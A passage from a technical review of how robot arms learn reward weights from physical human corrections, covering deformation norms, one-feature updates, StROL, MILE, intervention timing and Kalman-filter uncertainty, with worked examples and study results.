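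The gap widens with more waypoints. If the path had 101 waypoints, all but the first and last beside the laptop, and the owner moved the middle one by 1, the identity norm would still raise the count by 1, but the velocity norm would raise it by 50. Sampling a motion more finely makes a correction matter relatively less under the identity norm, so that norm is better suited to paths with few waypoints.

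Suppose there is now a vase beside the fourth waypoint, on the side the owner moved the cup towards. The owner wants the cup to stay away from the vase as well, and the robot has a feature for distance from the vase at that waypoint. A third feature, for smoothness, equals minus the sum of the squared sideways steps between waypoints.

| Feature | Change in count, identity | Change in count, velocity | Change in weight, identity | Change in weight, velocity |
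|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | +1 | +2 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Distance from vase | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Smoothness | −2 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Under the velocity norm, the robot learns that the owner likes having the cup near the vase, even though the owner never touched the fourth waypoint. The robot itself moved that waypoint towards the vase, then treated the result as evidence of a preference. A smaller α would not solve this. Halving α would give a laptop weight of +0.5, the same as under the identity norm, but the vase weight would still fall by 0.125.

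The identity norm introduces no error about the vase, but it does worse on smoothness. Its spike is so abrupt that the robot learns to penalize smooth motion twice as strongly as it learns to avoid the laptop. If the owner's true weight on each of the three features is 1, the spike is worse than the original path by 1, while the tent is better by 0.5. Leaving the other waypoints unchanged is therefore also a guess about what the owner wants, and it can be wrong.

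### Simple and cluttered scenes

Zhang and Dragan simulated scenes that varied in the number of object types, each with its own feature, and in the number of objects of each type. For every combination, they generated 25 environments and gave each one random true weights. The simulated person, who knew the best trajectory, responded to each plan by finding the moment when it was furthest from that trajectory and moving that waypoint exactly onto it. Zhang and Dragan measured regret, scaled so that the best trajectory scored 0 and the robot's initial straight line scored 1.

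In scenes with few objects and few object types, norms that spread the correction widely led to lower regret as learning went on. Their advantage shrank when there were many object types, and narrower norms did better in cluttered scenes. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the identity norm, except in cluttered scenes with many object types.

The vase example suggests why. When a laptop is the only object nearby, waypoints on either side of the corrected one usually need to move the same way, so a wide norm lets the robot learn from several waypoints at once. In a cluttered scene, those waypoints pass other objects, and moving them changes features the person was not thinking about. The simulated person always put the corrected waypoint in the right place, so the extra mistakes under wide norms came from the waypoints the robot filled in.

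The results are medians over the 25 environments, which could hide a few scenes where a wide spread went badly wrong. Zhang and Dragan also tuned the learning rate, their name for α, separately for each norm, and found that wider kernels needed lower rates. Using one rate for all of them would have been unfair, because a wide norm changes the counts much more than a narrow one. But because each norm was tuned, the simulations do not show how much worse it would perform with a badly chosen rate. A robot in a new home could end up with such a rate, since it would have no known true weights to tune against.

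### Twenty-six people correcting an arm

Zhang and Dragan then compared the identity and velocity norms, but not the Gaussian kernel, in a study of 26 students from the University of California, Berkeley, 15 of whom had a technical background. Participants taught a seven-joint JACO2 arm to keep a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. As in Bajcsy and colleagues' study, the experimenters assigned the objective and showed participants the best trajectory in advance.

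For each correction, a participant named a waypoint, and the arm moved there and went limp so that they could reposition it by hand. Every participant used both norms, in varying order, and could give up to five corrections with each, stopping early if the planned trajectory looked exactly right. The experimenters divided participants between two scenes, one meant to suit wide spreading and one meant to need more local corrections. Some participants could correct any waypoint, while others had to correct the one where the robot's trajectory differed most from the best trajectory. Each combination of scene and instruction therefore had only six or seven people on average.

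The velocity norm led to trajectories with higher reward under the assigned weights (F(1,277) = 48.3, p < 0.0001). Its advantage was clear in one scene and only marginally significant in the other. The identity norm did not do better in either scene, so the study did not reproduce the reversal seen in the simulations, even though one scene was included to produce it. Both scenes had one laptop, one table and three features, and were probably still simple compared with the simulated clutter.

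After every correction, participants rated their agreement that the corrected trajectory matched the one they had in mind, and that the robot's new plan did. Both ratings were higher with the velocity norm (F(1,22) = 37.1 for the corrected trajectory and 11.2 for the plan). The ratings of the corrected trajectory are the most direct evidence that people intend a smooth change when they move a single waypoint, though the participants had just seen a smooth trajectory and knew they were supposed to reproduce it.

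Participants also rated each norm as a whole:

| Statement | F(1,22) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood by the end how they wanted the task done | 6.67 | 0.017 |
| Its performance improved over time | 3.13 | 0.091 |
| They had to keep correcting it | 11.29 | 0.003 |
| Its response to corrections was easy to anticipate | 25.20 | < 0.0001 |
| It was easy to interact with physically | 0.08 | 0.78 |
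| They knew what to do to get the task done correctly | 16.02 | 0.0006 |

The significant differences favoured the velocity norm. The largest was in how easy the robot was to anticipate. Bajcsy and colleagues' learning robot had been no better than impedance control on this measure, but the two results are compatible because the baseline here learned from spikes, whereas impedance control does not learn. Physical interaction felt equally easy, as expected, because the norm affects only what the robot does with the correction afterwards.

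People who chose where to correct produced higher-reward trajectories than people who were told to correct the largest difference (p = 0.041), but they gave lower ratings to how well the corrected trajectory matched what they had in mind (p = 0.049). One possible explanation is that correcting the largest difference makes the trajectory look most like the target, while the weights depend on feature counts, which may change more usefully at another point. But both p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and each person tried only one strategy, so the lower ratings may only reflect stricter raters. At most, the result suggests that designers don't need to tell people which waypoint to correct.

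### The trajectory nobody approved

Zhang and Dragan carry over the regret guarantee from coactive learning, which requires corrections to close, on average, some fraction of the gap to the best trajectory. But this condition applies to the whole trajectory the robot constructs, and the person chose only one waypoint of it.

In the vase example, suppose the owner's true weights are 1 for the laptop, 5 for the vase and 0 for smoothness. Moving only the third waypoint improves the path by 1, but after the robot spreads the change under the velocity norm, the path is 0.5 worse than the original. Extrapolation can repeatedly turn good corrections into bad ones like this if the norm does not suit the scene. If the extrapolated trajectories fall short of the required improvement by 0.5 on average, and the required fraction is one half, the regret bound never drops below 1.

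Even when the condition is met, an individual weight can move the wrong way. An owner with a weight of 1 on the laptop, 1 on the vase and 0 on smoothness would find the spread-out path better than the original by 1.5, but the update would still lower the robot's weight on the vase. The guarantee covers the total reward of the robot's plans, so later corrections may have to repair individual weights.

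Participants in the study saw and rated the extrapolated trajectories, but the robot learned from every trajectory regardless of its rating. Letting people reject a poor extrapolation before the update would be a simple safeguard, but it would take extra time and be hard to fit into a correction made while the arm is moving.

Keeping the ends of the motion fixed is another assumption. A person who moves the arm because it is heading for the wrong place wants the last waypoint to change, which no choice of A allows while the end is fixed. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, study this situation by estimating where the gripper should end up from where the person takes hold of it, which way the person first moves it, and when the person steps in. Adding the timing improved these early estimates, but it did little to make the estimated goal more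 precise once the robot also knew where the person had let go.

### Learning the norm

Zhang and Dragan say the biggest limitation of their method is having to choose a norm in advance, and they suggest learning it from the user. Dragan and colleagues had already learned from users how to adapt a demonstration, and found that this could make the adapted motions considerably more accurate. Little work since then has done the same for reward learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a fixed norm based on acceleration and mentions that others are possible. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several corrections together, but the designer still has to choose both μ and A.

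The closest recent work adapts trajectories without learning a reward. In *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026), a robot learns a motion from four demonstrations and also learns how much they vary at each moment. A user can then adjust the motion by hand, but has to push further to get the same change where the demonstrations agreed closely. The designer still picks the kernel that links one moment to another, but the demonstrations influence how easily the user can change each part of the path. Such a robot might leave the cup's path past the vase unchanged if every demonstration had kept to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would improve the weights a robot learns from corrections.

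Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, give separate evidence that it matters how far a correction is extended. Their method trains a policy rather than learning a reward. When a person takes over, it predicts where the robot would have gone and assumes the person would have preferred the same corrective action at each of the next L predicted steps. A small L leaves out risky situations that the robot will meet later, while a large L applies the correction where the person might have done something else. Their bound on the policy's shortfall has one term that falls as L grows and another that rises.

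In a driving simulator, the success rate rose as L increased from 2 to 4 steps (0.4 seconds) and eventually fell at larger values. A table-wiping task also used an L of 4, but fitting a ring over a peg used 6, which supports the view that no single value suits every task. As with σ, the designer has to find L by trial.

### Doing without an intended trajectory

Zhang and Dragan also suggest skipping the intended trajectory and judging the corrected action by the reward it would eventually lead to. Bajcsy and colleagues' exact observation model does this, but was too slow to use during a task.

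Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* that constructing an intended trajectory adds settings to tune and may introduce artefacts that harm learning. Their method instead uses only the direction of a correction, which it treats as a change to the robot's control input at one moment. They assume that a small enough change in that direction would increase the true reward. They use a model of the robot's dynamics, rather than the norm, to work out how the change would affect the rest of the motion.

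Because the reward is linear in the weights, each correction rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the current estimate. The robot takes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region as its next estimate. With r features, each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume. This guarantee applies to the weights themselves, whereas the coactive guarantee applies only to the reward of the resulting plans.

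Jin and colleagues compared their method with the deformation method, using the velocity-type matrix, on a simulated pendulum. With corrections of size 0.001, the deformation method's regret fell to zero, although it settled on the wrong weights. With corrections a quarter larger, regret rose sharply after about 30 corrections. They attribute the rise to over-correction, since only small changes improve a motion that is already near the best one, and a correction of constant size eventually overshoots. The runs used different random correction times, so size may not be the only reason. Still, the result shows how sensitive the deformation method can be even after tuning, which Zhang and Dragan's comparison could not show.

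With the directional method, one correction in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the true weights. The remedy is to average several corrections before each update. Jin and colleagues tested the method with people on two games and with a real quadrotor, so their results don't show how well it would work when someone pushes a seven-joint arm.

More recent methods compare only the part of the motion the person changed. Mehta and Losey train a reward model to score the corrected snippet higher than slightly altered versions of it. This avoids guessing the rest of the trajectory, but the designer still chooses the norm matrix that determines the shape of the alterations. Wang can also compare only the changed part because people guided the arm through a whole stretch of movement, which leaves much less to fill in than a single waypoint.

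Wang's results also suggest that the robot infers the goal more accurately when it compares the corrected and planned motions at many points. With a neural network, matching the two at 30 points gave an error of 0.07, and comparing only their average values raised it to 0.70. Feature counts are totals over the whole trajectory, so the standard weight update discards the same kind of detail. However, Wang has not yet used the learned values to control a robot, and a person who moves only one waypoint does not provide 30 points to compare.

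## Working out which parts of a correction were meant

Even if the robot reconstructs the intended trajectory perfectly, it still has to infer why the person wanted it. A push seldom changes only one feature. Someone who takes hold of a seven-joint arm to lower a cup will usually turn the wrist a little too, which changes the cup's tilt as well as its height. Other side effects are unavoidable however skilfully the person pushes, because a path that avoids the laptop is longer than one that crosses it.

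The standard update changes the weight of every feature whose count has changed, so it treats all these effects as intended. Losey and colleagues call the result unintended learning. The person has to notice that the robot now tilts the cup, then push again to undo this, and the second push also has side effects.

### One feature at a time

Their remedy, which they first published in 2018, is to assume that each correction has a single purpose. Let ΔΦ be the list of changes in the feature counts, Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). If the person wanted to change only the weight on feature i, and pushed perfectly, the counts would change in the same direction as they do when the robot replans with a slightly different weight on that feature:

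$$J_i = \frac{\partial \Phi(\xi_r)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

J_i has an entry for every feature, because a higher weight on laptop clearance also makes the best route longer. Real pushes follow this direction only roughly, so the model makes a change more probable the better it lines up with J_i:

$$P(\Delta\Phi \mid i) \propto e^{|J_i \cdot \Delta\Phi|}$$

The absolute value is there because the person may want more or less of the feature. The robot picks the feature that makes the observed change most probable.

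Computing J_i during a push is too slow, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes that feature's own count. J_i then has only one non-zero entry, and the most probable feature is the one whose count changed most. The robot updates that weight and leaves the others alone:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi_i \quad \text{for the } i \text{ with the largest } |\Delta\Phi_i|$$

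This only works if the features have comparable scales. If the robot measured tilt in degrees and height in metres, it would almost always pick tilt. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise the features to be equally sensitive.

In the earlier numerical example, the owner's push changed clearance from the laptop more than directness. The one-feature update therefore raises the clearance weight from 0.1 to 0.3, as the all-features update did, but keeps the directness weight at 0.5. The corrected route still overtakes the planned one, by 0.53 to 0.51, but its lead is half as large as under the all-features update. The wide detour, which that update had moved into second place, is now last at 0.47.

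The simplified rule can misread a correction when a side effect is bigger than the intended change. If gaining a little clearance takes a very long detour, the full model can still identify the correction as a wish for clearance, but the simplified rule will treat it as a preference for long routes.

### Noisy pushes in simulation and in the laboratory

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a flat simulated world. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how close it came to their own body, while the robot began with both weights at zero. When the person pushed perfectly, the rules gave identical results. A noisier person, who also tended to pull the cup towards their body, had to correct the robot at 5.24 timesteps on average with the all-features update and at 3.56 with the one-feature update. The all-features robot wrongly learned early on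 that the person wanted the cup nearby, and the person had to undo this with later pushes. The simulation shows that the one-feature update can filter out this kind of error, but the experimenters had built the error into the simulated person's behaviour.

In the user study, which is a harder test, twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a JACO2 arm that took a cup from them and put it on a table. The robot had features for the length of the motion, the cup's height above the table and its tilt. Only the weight on height was wrong in one task, while the weights on height and tilt were both wrong in the other. Everyone saw the desired motion first, then did both tasks with both rules.

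| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup height in the final plan | All-features better (p < 0.001) | One-feature better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup tilt in the final plan | One-feature better | One-feature better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature | Fewer with one-feature |
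| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The clearest result is the drop in wrong-way changes, for both the tilt weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the height weight (F = 22.02). Participants also rated the one-feature robot better at updating what they had meant to change (p = 0.031) and at not making them undo things (p < 0.01). But they did not feel more successful at teaching it, and they pushed just as hard and as long. Regret over the motion the robot carried out was also similar overall.

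The one-feature update did poorly on height in the simpler task, even though people had only one thing to fix there, as the rule assumes. A likely reason is that the rule sometimes picks the wrong feature. If a push improves the height feature by 0.2 but accidentally worsens the tilt feature by 0.3, the one-feature update learns only from the accidental change in tilt, while the all-features update also learns from the intended change in height.

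### A person who means two things at once

In the second task, the experimenters told participants which rule the robot was using and how the rules differed. They did not tell anyone to fix one feature at a time, but participants knew enough to do so. The task is therefore not quite a test of what happens when someone wants to change two features together.

Consider an owner who doesn't know the rule and lowers and levels the cup in a single movement. Say the planned motion is 0.4 short of what the owner wants on height and 0.3 short on tilt, the owner corrects both fully every time, and each update halves the gap for the feature it changes. These are the gaps that remain:

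| Updates so far | All-features (height, tilt) | One-feature (height, tilt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.08 |

The one-feature rule eventually corrects both features, but it takes twice as many updates, and with five wrong features it would take about five times as many. The extra updates matter less while the owner keeps hold of the arm, because the robot can update at every timestep and switch between features during one push. But if the owner gives a short shove and lets go after one update, the cup is lower but just as tilted, and the owner has good reason to think the robot ignored half of the correction.

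The rule therefore suits people who push clumsily to correct one thing, but it slows down people who push precisely to correct several. Asking the person which feature they meant would remove the ambiguity but add a step.

### Training the learning rule on clumsy people

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, keep all the features in play and change the learning rule itself. They treat the robot's estimate as a moving point that each push should bring closer to the true weights. If the current error is e = θ* − θ and a push changes the weights by Δθ, the new squared error is ‖e − Δθ‖². Multiplying this out shows that the error shrinks exactly when

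$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2 < 2\, e \cdot \Delta\theta$$

This condition allows some unintended learning. Suppose the height weight should rise by 0.4 and the tilt weight is already right, so e = (0.4, 0). A push that changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1) makes the tilt weight slightly wrong but still reduces the total error, since 0.05 is less than 0.16. A change of (0.1, −0.3) increases the total error, since 0.10 is more than 0.08.

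The robot can't check the condition during a real task because it does not have θ*. Mehta and colleagues therefore simulate people beforehand. They draw true weights from a prior, generate noisy pushes that would teach those weights, and train a neural network to add an adjustment to the usual update so that as many pushes as possible fall inside the basin. This adjustment can't be larger than the usual update, so it can cancel the update but never reverse it.

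In simulations with a robot arm, the trained rule led to less regret than the plain update or the one-feature rule, even when the simulated people were noisier than in training. When they wanted things the prior had not included, it was no longer significantly better than either (p = 0.40 against the plain update and 0.30 against the one-feature rule).

Twelve people then taught a Franka Panda arm to carry a cup around a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the robot when it used the trained rule than when it used the one-feature rule, and it ended with lower regret (p < 0.05 for both). With the one-feature rule, some participants gave up after a few corrections. But part of the trained rule's advantage comes from its prior, which included the desired behaviour for two of the three tasks and so gave rough information about what people would ask for. The one-feature rule had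 no such information. Mehta and colleagues report that an accurate model of people's noise helps even without a prior, but a designer still has to supply one or the other. They also warn that an unrestricted correction would pull the estimate towards the expected preferences and leave people unable to teach anything else.

### Corrections that only make sense together

Every method so far interprets each push separately. The likelihood of a series of pushes is then the product of their individual likelihoods, which assumes that the person chooses each push without considering the last one or planning the next.

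*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, by Li, Canberk, Losey and Sadigh, gives an example of a correction with an unintended effect. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the table. The owner wants the bag put somewhere else without being squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm away from the wet patch and distorts the bag, and the second moves the other arm to match. Taken alone, the first push is evidence that the owner does not mind distorting the bag. The one-feature rule would not reliably help, because the distortion may well be the largest change.

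Li and colleagues score the whole series. Each push deforms the trajectory left by the one before, giving ξ¹, ξ² and so on up to ξᴷ. The accumulated evidence for a set of weights is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho^{K-k} R(\xi^k, \theta) - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert u_h^k \rVert^2$$

where ρ sets how much the earlier trajectories count and η is the price of effort. The first sum rewards the intermediate trajectories as well as the final one, on the assumption that people will not wreck the groceries just to reach the right place sooner. The second makes a reward function less likely if it would render some of the pushes unnecessary.

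The robot then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any series of K pushes could have reached under the same weights:

$$P(\xi^1, \dots, \xi^K \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

This comparison keeps the owner's first push from being misread as a lack of concern for the bag. Someone who cares about the bag still has to distort it briefly, because nobody can push both arms at once. The best possible series under weights that value the bag contains the same brief distortion, so the owner's series comes close to it and those weights remain likely.

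Finding D*(θ) means choosing when and how to push. Li and colleagues pick the times at random, optimise the pushes for those times, and keep the best result. This is slow, but it depends only on the initial plan and θ, so the robot can do it in advance for a set of candidate weights and look up the results during the task.

Nine people gave five series of corrections each to two Franka Panda arms carrying a grocery bag. The robot had to identify the assigned reward from three candidates:

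| How the robot interpreted the corrections | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| As a connected series | 82.22% |
| By the final trajectory only | 53.33% |
| One by one, as independent events | 31.11% |

The independent method did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three candidates. Sometimes it favoured the right reward at first but stopped favouring it after more pushes. The final trajectory was not enough to identify the reward either, because people never got both arms exactly right for the whole motion.

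Li and colleagues chose a task in which the corrections were bound to depend on each other. In an online study, 15 people steered simulated robots with arrow keys. With one robot, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the whole series of corrections, but with two robots it worked less well. Modelling the whole series may therefore help little when one arm is carrying one cup. The test also used only three candidates, so it doesn't show how the method would cope with continuous weights on many features, where the robot would need far more precomputed scores.

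### The decision to step in

A series of corrections also has gaps in it, during which the person watched and did nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the choice between watching and stepping in. They point out that people have to decide before they see what the robot does next, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do. If the person's own action would be a, the probability that they intervene in state s is

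$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a) = F\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

Here Q is the long-term reward of an action, π̂ is the person's mental model of the robot, c is the effort of intervening, and F is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. People are more likely to grab the arm when it heads for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because more is at stake. They are less likely to grab it when intervening takes more effort.

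MILE uses this model to train a policy directly, without a separate reward function. When a real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods without such a model hardly improved. In a study with ten people, it also predicted interventions better than a neural network trained to classify them. Korkmaz and Bıyık note two weaknesses in the model, which uses only the current state and is based on the assumption that people understand the robot accurately.

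Wang and Fitzgerald, in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, instead use the period leading up to the intervention. Their 876 corrections come from a set of 3,585 that Wang and colleagues describe. Each of the 120 participants watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put shapes into matching holes. The arm followed preset motions, some aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. Wang and Fitzgerald exclude corrections from the last 10% of the planned motion because these leave little to compare.

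Each correction becomes a set of statements that one moment was better than another. Besides comparing the corrected motion with the planned one, Wang and Fitzgerald compare moments before the intervention, under two hypotheses:

- **Monotonic decrease.** The person thinks the robot's behaviour is getting steadily worse until they step in, so every moment before the intervention is better than the next one.
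- **Peak and drop.** The robot first seems to be doing well, reaches a peak, and then gets worse. Moments before the peak are worse than the ones that follow them, and moments after it are better. Nobody can observe the peak, so the method alternates between guessing where it lies and refitting the value function.

A small neural network learns a value for each moment that agrees with as many of these pairs as possible. The two hypotheses did differently on the two test tasks, inferring the person's goal and forecasting when the person will step in:

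| Source of the comparisons | Goal inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned motion | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Monotonic decrease | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The simpler hypothesis performed better on both tasks. Comparing each moment with every later one, rather than only with its neighbour, made goal inference worse under both hypotheses. An intervention therefore seems to carry more information about small local changes than about the ranking of the whole motion.

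Wang and Fitzgerald's best overall method keeps two value functions, one from the steady decline and one from the corrected motion. It beat a version of MILE on both tasks (p < 0.001). It also maintained its performance on people whose corrections it had not trained on, while the MILE version got worse at inferring their goals. However, they had to modify MILE to output values instead of a policy, so the result doesn't show that the original MILE is worse at the task it was designed for.

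The goal inference results can't show whether people really feel a steady decline, because Wang and Fitzgerald trained the value functions to make the true goals the best explanation of the pairs. Better evidence comes from a test in which they shuffled the order of the learned values before forecasting. The values themselves didn't change, but errors rose for five of the six methods, including the one based on steady decline. The order of events before an intervention clearly matters, which is a problem for models that use only the current state. But every motion in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the test covers only when people step in, not whether they will.

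### When nobody intervenes

Under the standard update, the robot learns nothing from a motion that nobody corrects. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) takes the lack of a correction to mean that the behaviour was good enough. The robot learns a score for each action in each state, subject to three conditions. Actions that the person let pass must score above a threshold, and actions just before a takeover must score below it. During the takeover, the person's action must score higher than any alternative. The first condition requires the robot's action to be acceptable, but not necessarily the best.

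They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, counting the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. On a sharp right turn, the car that learned from both the takeovers and the stretches without them needed 311 samples of human driving before it stopped hitting things. A car that learned only from the takeovers needed 223, but it weaved and jerked. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the first car and 0.0114 for the human. Takeovers are mostly sharp recoveries, so a robot that learns only from them learns to swerve. The stretches without takeovers gave the first car examples of ordinary, acceptable driving.

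The driver in that test was an expert told to intervene as consistently as possible. When Spencer and colleagues simulated an inconsistent expert, the robot's performance levelled off at a lower level. A simulated expert who hardly ever intervened taught the robot little, and one who intervened constantly kept it from making mistakes it could have learned from.

MILE's formula helps show how much a robot can infer when its owner does nothing. Suppose the coffee robot heads for the laptop and starts with even odds on whether its owner is careful or indifferent. For a careful owner, stepping in is worth 2 more than letting the robot carry on, while for an indifferent owner the two are worth the same.

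| Situation | Careful owner steps in | Indifferent owner steps in | Probability of a careful owner if nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm within easy reach, c = 1 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Arm hard to reach, c = 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 46% |
| Within reach, but the owner expects the robot to turn away | 16% | 16% | 50% |

In the first case, the robot can reasonably conclude that the owner doesn't mind. In the second it learns almost nothing, and in the third it learns nothing, because a careful owner who trusts the robot behaves just like an indifferent one. A robot that assumed the first case every time would become confident that coffee over the laptop is fine.

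Many participants in Wang and colleagues' dataset didn't intervene until the end of the motion, even though some motions were heading for the wrong hole. Counting all but the last second or two as good enough would mistakenly approve most of a motion toward the wrong hole. The same group had found earlier that people intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent, so the timing of an intervention partly reflects the person's opinion of the robot.

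A robot can reasonably treat the absence of a correction as weak evidence that its motion was acceptable, provided the person was watching, could have reached the arm and understood where it was going. This is not evidence that the motion was the best one. It also can't isolate a preference for any one feature, because a person who lets the robot carry a cup past has accepted the cup's height, tilt and route together.

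## Representing uncertainty about what the person wants

A robot that stores only one weight per feature cannot distinguish indifference from missing information. For example, its weight for carrying cups over the table may be zero because the owner has watched this happen many times without minding, or because the situation has never come up.

Losey and O'Malley describe how the standard update goes wrong when the laptop is near the table. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, the new route also misses the table, and the update lowers the weights for both. The robot then avoids the table too, although the owner might have liked it to go that way. The one-feature update would leave the table weight at the value the designer guessed, but would not record that this value is still a guess. After this push, the robot should be fairly sure about the laptop and unsure about the table.

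### Why the basic update never grows more certain

The basic update moves the mean of the robot's Gaussian prior but leaves the variance at α. A robot that starts with a variance of 0.5 still has a variance of 0.5 after a hundred corrections, whether or not they were consistent. The variance stays fixed because Laplace's approximation makes the log-likelihood linear in θ, and evidence narrows a Gaussian only if the log-likelihood is curved.

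The exact likelihood is curved because its normalising integral adds curvature equal to the variance of the feature count across the trajectories the person might have chosen. Under this likelihood, a correction would make the robot more certain about features that vary a lot across those trajectories. Laplace's method removes this curvature along with the integral.

### A Kalman filter for corrections

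Losey and O'Malley get the uncertainty back with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is θ and the measurements are feature counts:

$$\theta_{\text{now}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \text{drift}$$

$$\Phi(\xi_h) = \Phi(\xi_*(\theta_{\text{now}})) + \text{error}$$

The first line lets preferences drift a little between corrections, since people may not know exactly what they want. In the second, ξ_*(θ) is the best trajectory under the weights θ. The person aims for that trajectory's feature counts but misses by a random error, because guiding an arm with many joints is hard. The drift and the error are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances M and N, respectively.

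The filter stores a mean estimate θ̂ and a covariance matrix P. It also needs a matrix H, which gives the change in the best trajectory's feature counts for a small change in each weight. The columns of H are the vectors J_i from the full version of the one-feature method. After each correction, the robot computes

$$K = (P + M)H^\top \big[H(P + M)H^\top + N\big]^{-1}$$

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + K\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

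$$P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)(P + M)$$

The middle line is the basic update with the gain K in place of the learning rate α. The gain is high when the robot is unsure and low when corrections are noisy. Because K is a matrix, each feature has its own learning rate, and a change in one feature count can alter the weight on another feature. Losey and O'Malley use an unscented Kalman filter in their simulations because the best route does not change smoothly with the weights. This filter tries several nearby weights instead of using a derivative.

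Take one feature with H = N = P = 1 and no drift. The first gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, which leaves a variance of 1/2. The second is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, which leaves a variance of 1/3. If the first correction raises the feature count by 0.8 and the second by 0.3, the filter goes through these values:

| | Gain | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 1 |
| After the first correction | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
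| After the second correction | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The basic update with α = 1/2 would have reached 0.55 and would keep moving by half of every difference, but the filter's gain is only 1/11 at the tenth correction.

Drift keeps the gain from shrinking to zero. With M = 1/2 in the same example, the gain settles at 1/2, so under this filter, a fixed learning rate suits an owner whose preferences keep changing. A shrinking rate is better when the owner's preferences are stable and their corrections are noisy.

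### Which object the push was about

The off-diagonal entries of P matter most when one push has two explanations. Suppose the laptop and the table are so close that a route clears both or neither. A lower weight on either object then moves the route away from both, so every entry of H is 1. The robot starts with no preference about either object, the noise in each feature count has variance 1, and there is no drift. The owner's first push lowers both feature counts by 1. In a later scene with only the laptop, a second push lowers the laptop count by 0.8.

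| | Laptop weight | Table weight | Laptop variance | Table variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the push near both | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| After the push near the laptop alone | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The first push is evidence that the owner minds at least one of the objects. The variance of the sum of the two weights falls from 2 to 0.4, but the variance of their difference stays at 2, so their covariance is negative. The second push then changes the robot's estimate of the table weight, although the table was not in the scene. Since the laptop now accounts for more of the first push, the table accounts for less, and its weight moves back towards zero. The basic update would have left the table weight unchanged.

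In Losey and O'Malley's example, too, the filter makes the robot more certain about the laptop than about the table only if some scene involves them to different degrees, for instance if the planned path runs straight over the laptop and only brushes the table. After a push that clears both equally, the robot is equally unsure about both.

### Corrections that should have raised doubts

The formula for P_new does not contain the correction itself. In the one-feature example, the variance after the second correction is 1/3 whether the count rose by 0.3 or fell by 5. If an owner pushes the cup away from the laptop nine times and then shoves it towards the laptop, the estimate moves a little and the robot comes out surer than before. (The new estimate can change H for the next correction, but nothing registers the contradiction.)

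A full Bayesian belief can become less certain after a correction. Suppose a robot is 90% sure its owner is careful, and the owner gives it a push that an indifferent owner would be nine times as likely to give as a careful one. The robot's confidence that its owner is careful then drops to 50%. Doubt about whether any of the available weights fit the person needs a separate measure.

The variance can also be too small because the noise model is wrong. Losey and O'Malley define a correction as any improvement, but their filter treats it as a noisy attempt at the best trajectory. Jain and colleagues had found that a method built on a similar assumption did much worse than the perceptron. The assumption does less harm in the filter, which moves its estimate only part of the way each time, but the variance can still end up too small. Suppose the true weight is 1, the robot starts at 0 as in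 the one-feature example, and each push closes only a quarter of the remaining gap in the count. After ten pushes, the estimate is 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the true weight is about two standard deviations away.

The filter also assumes that errors in successive corrections are independent, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* treats corrections as connected. If all ten pushes shared the same error, for example because the owner always pulls the arm slightly towards their body, they would give no more information than one push. The variance should then be 1/2, but the filter would calculate 1/11.

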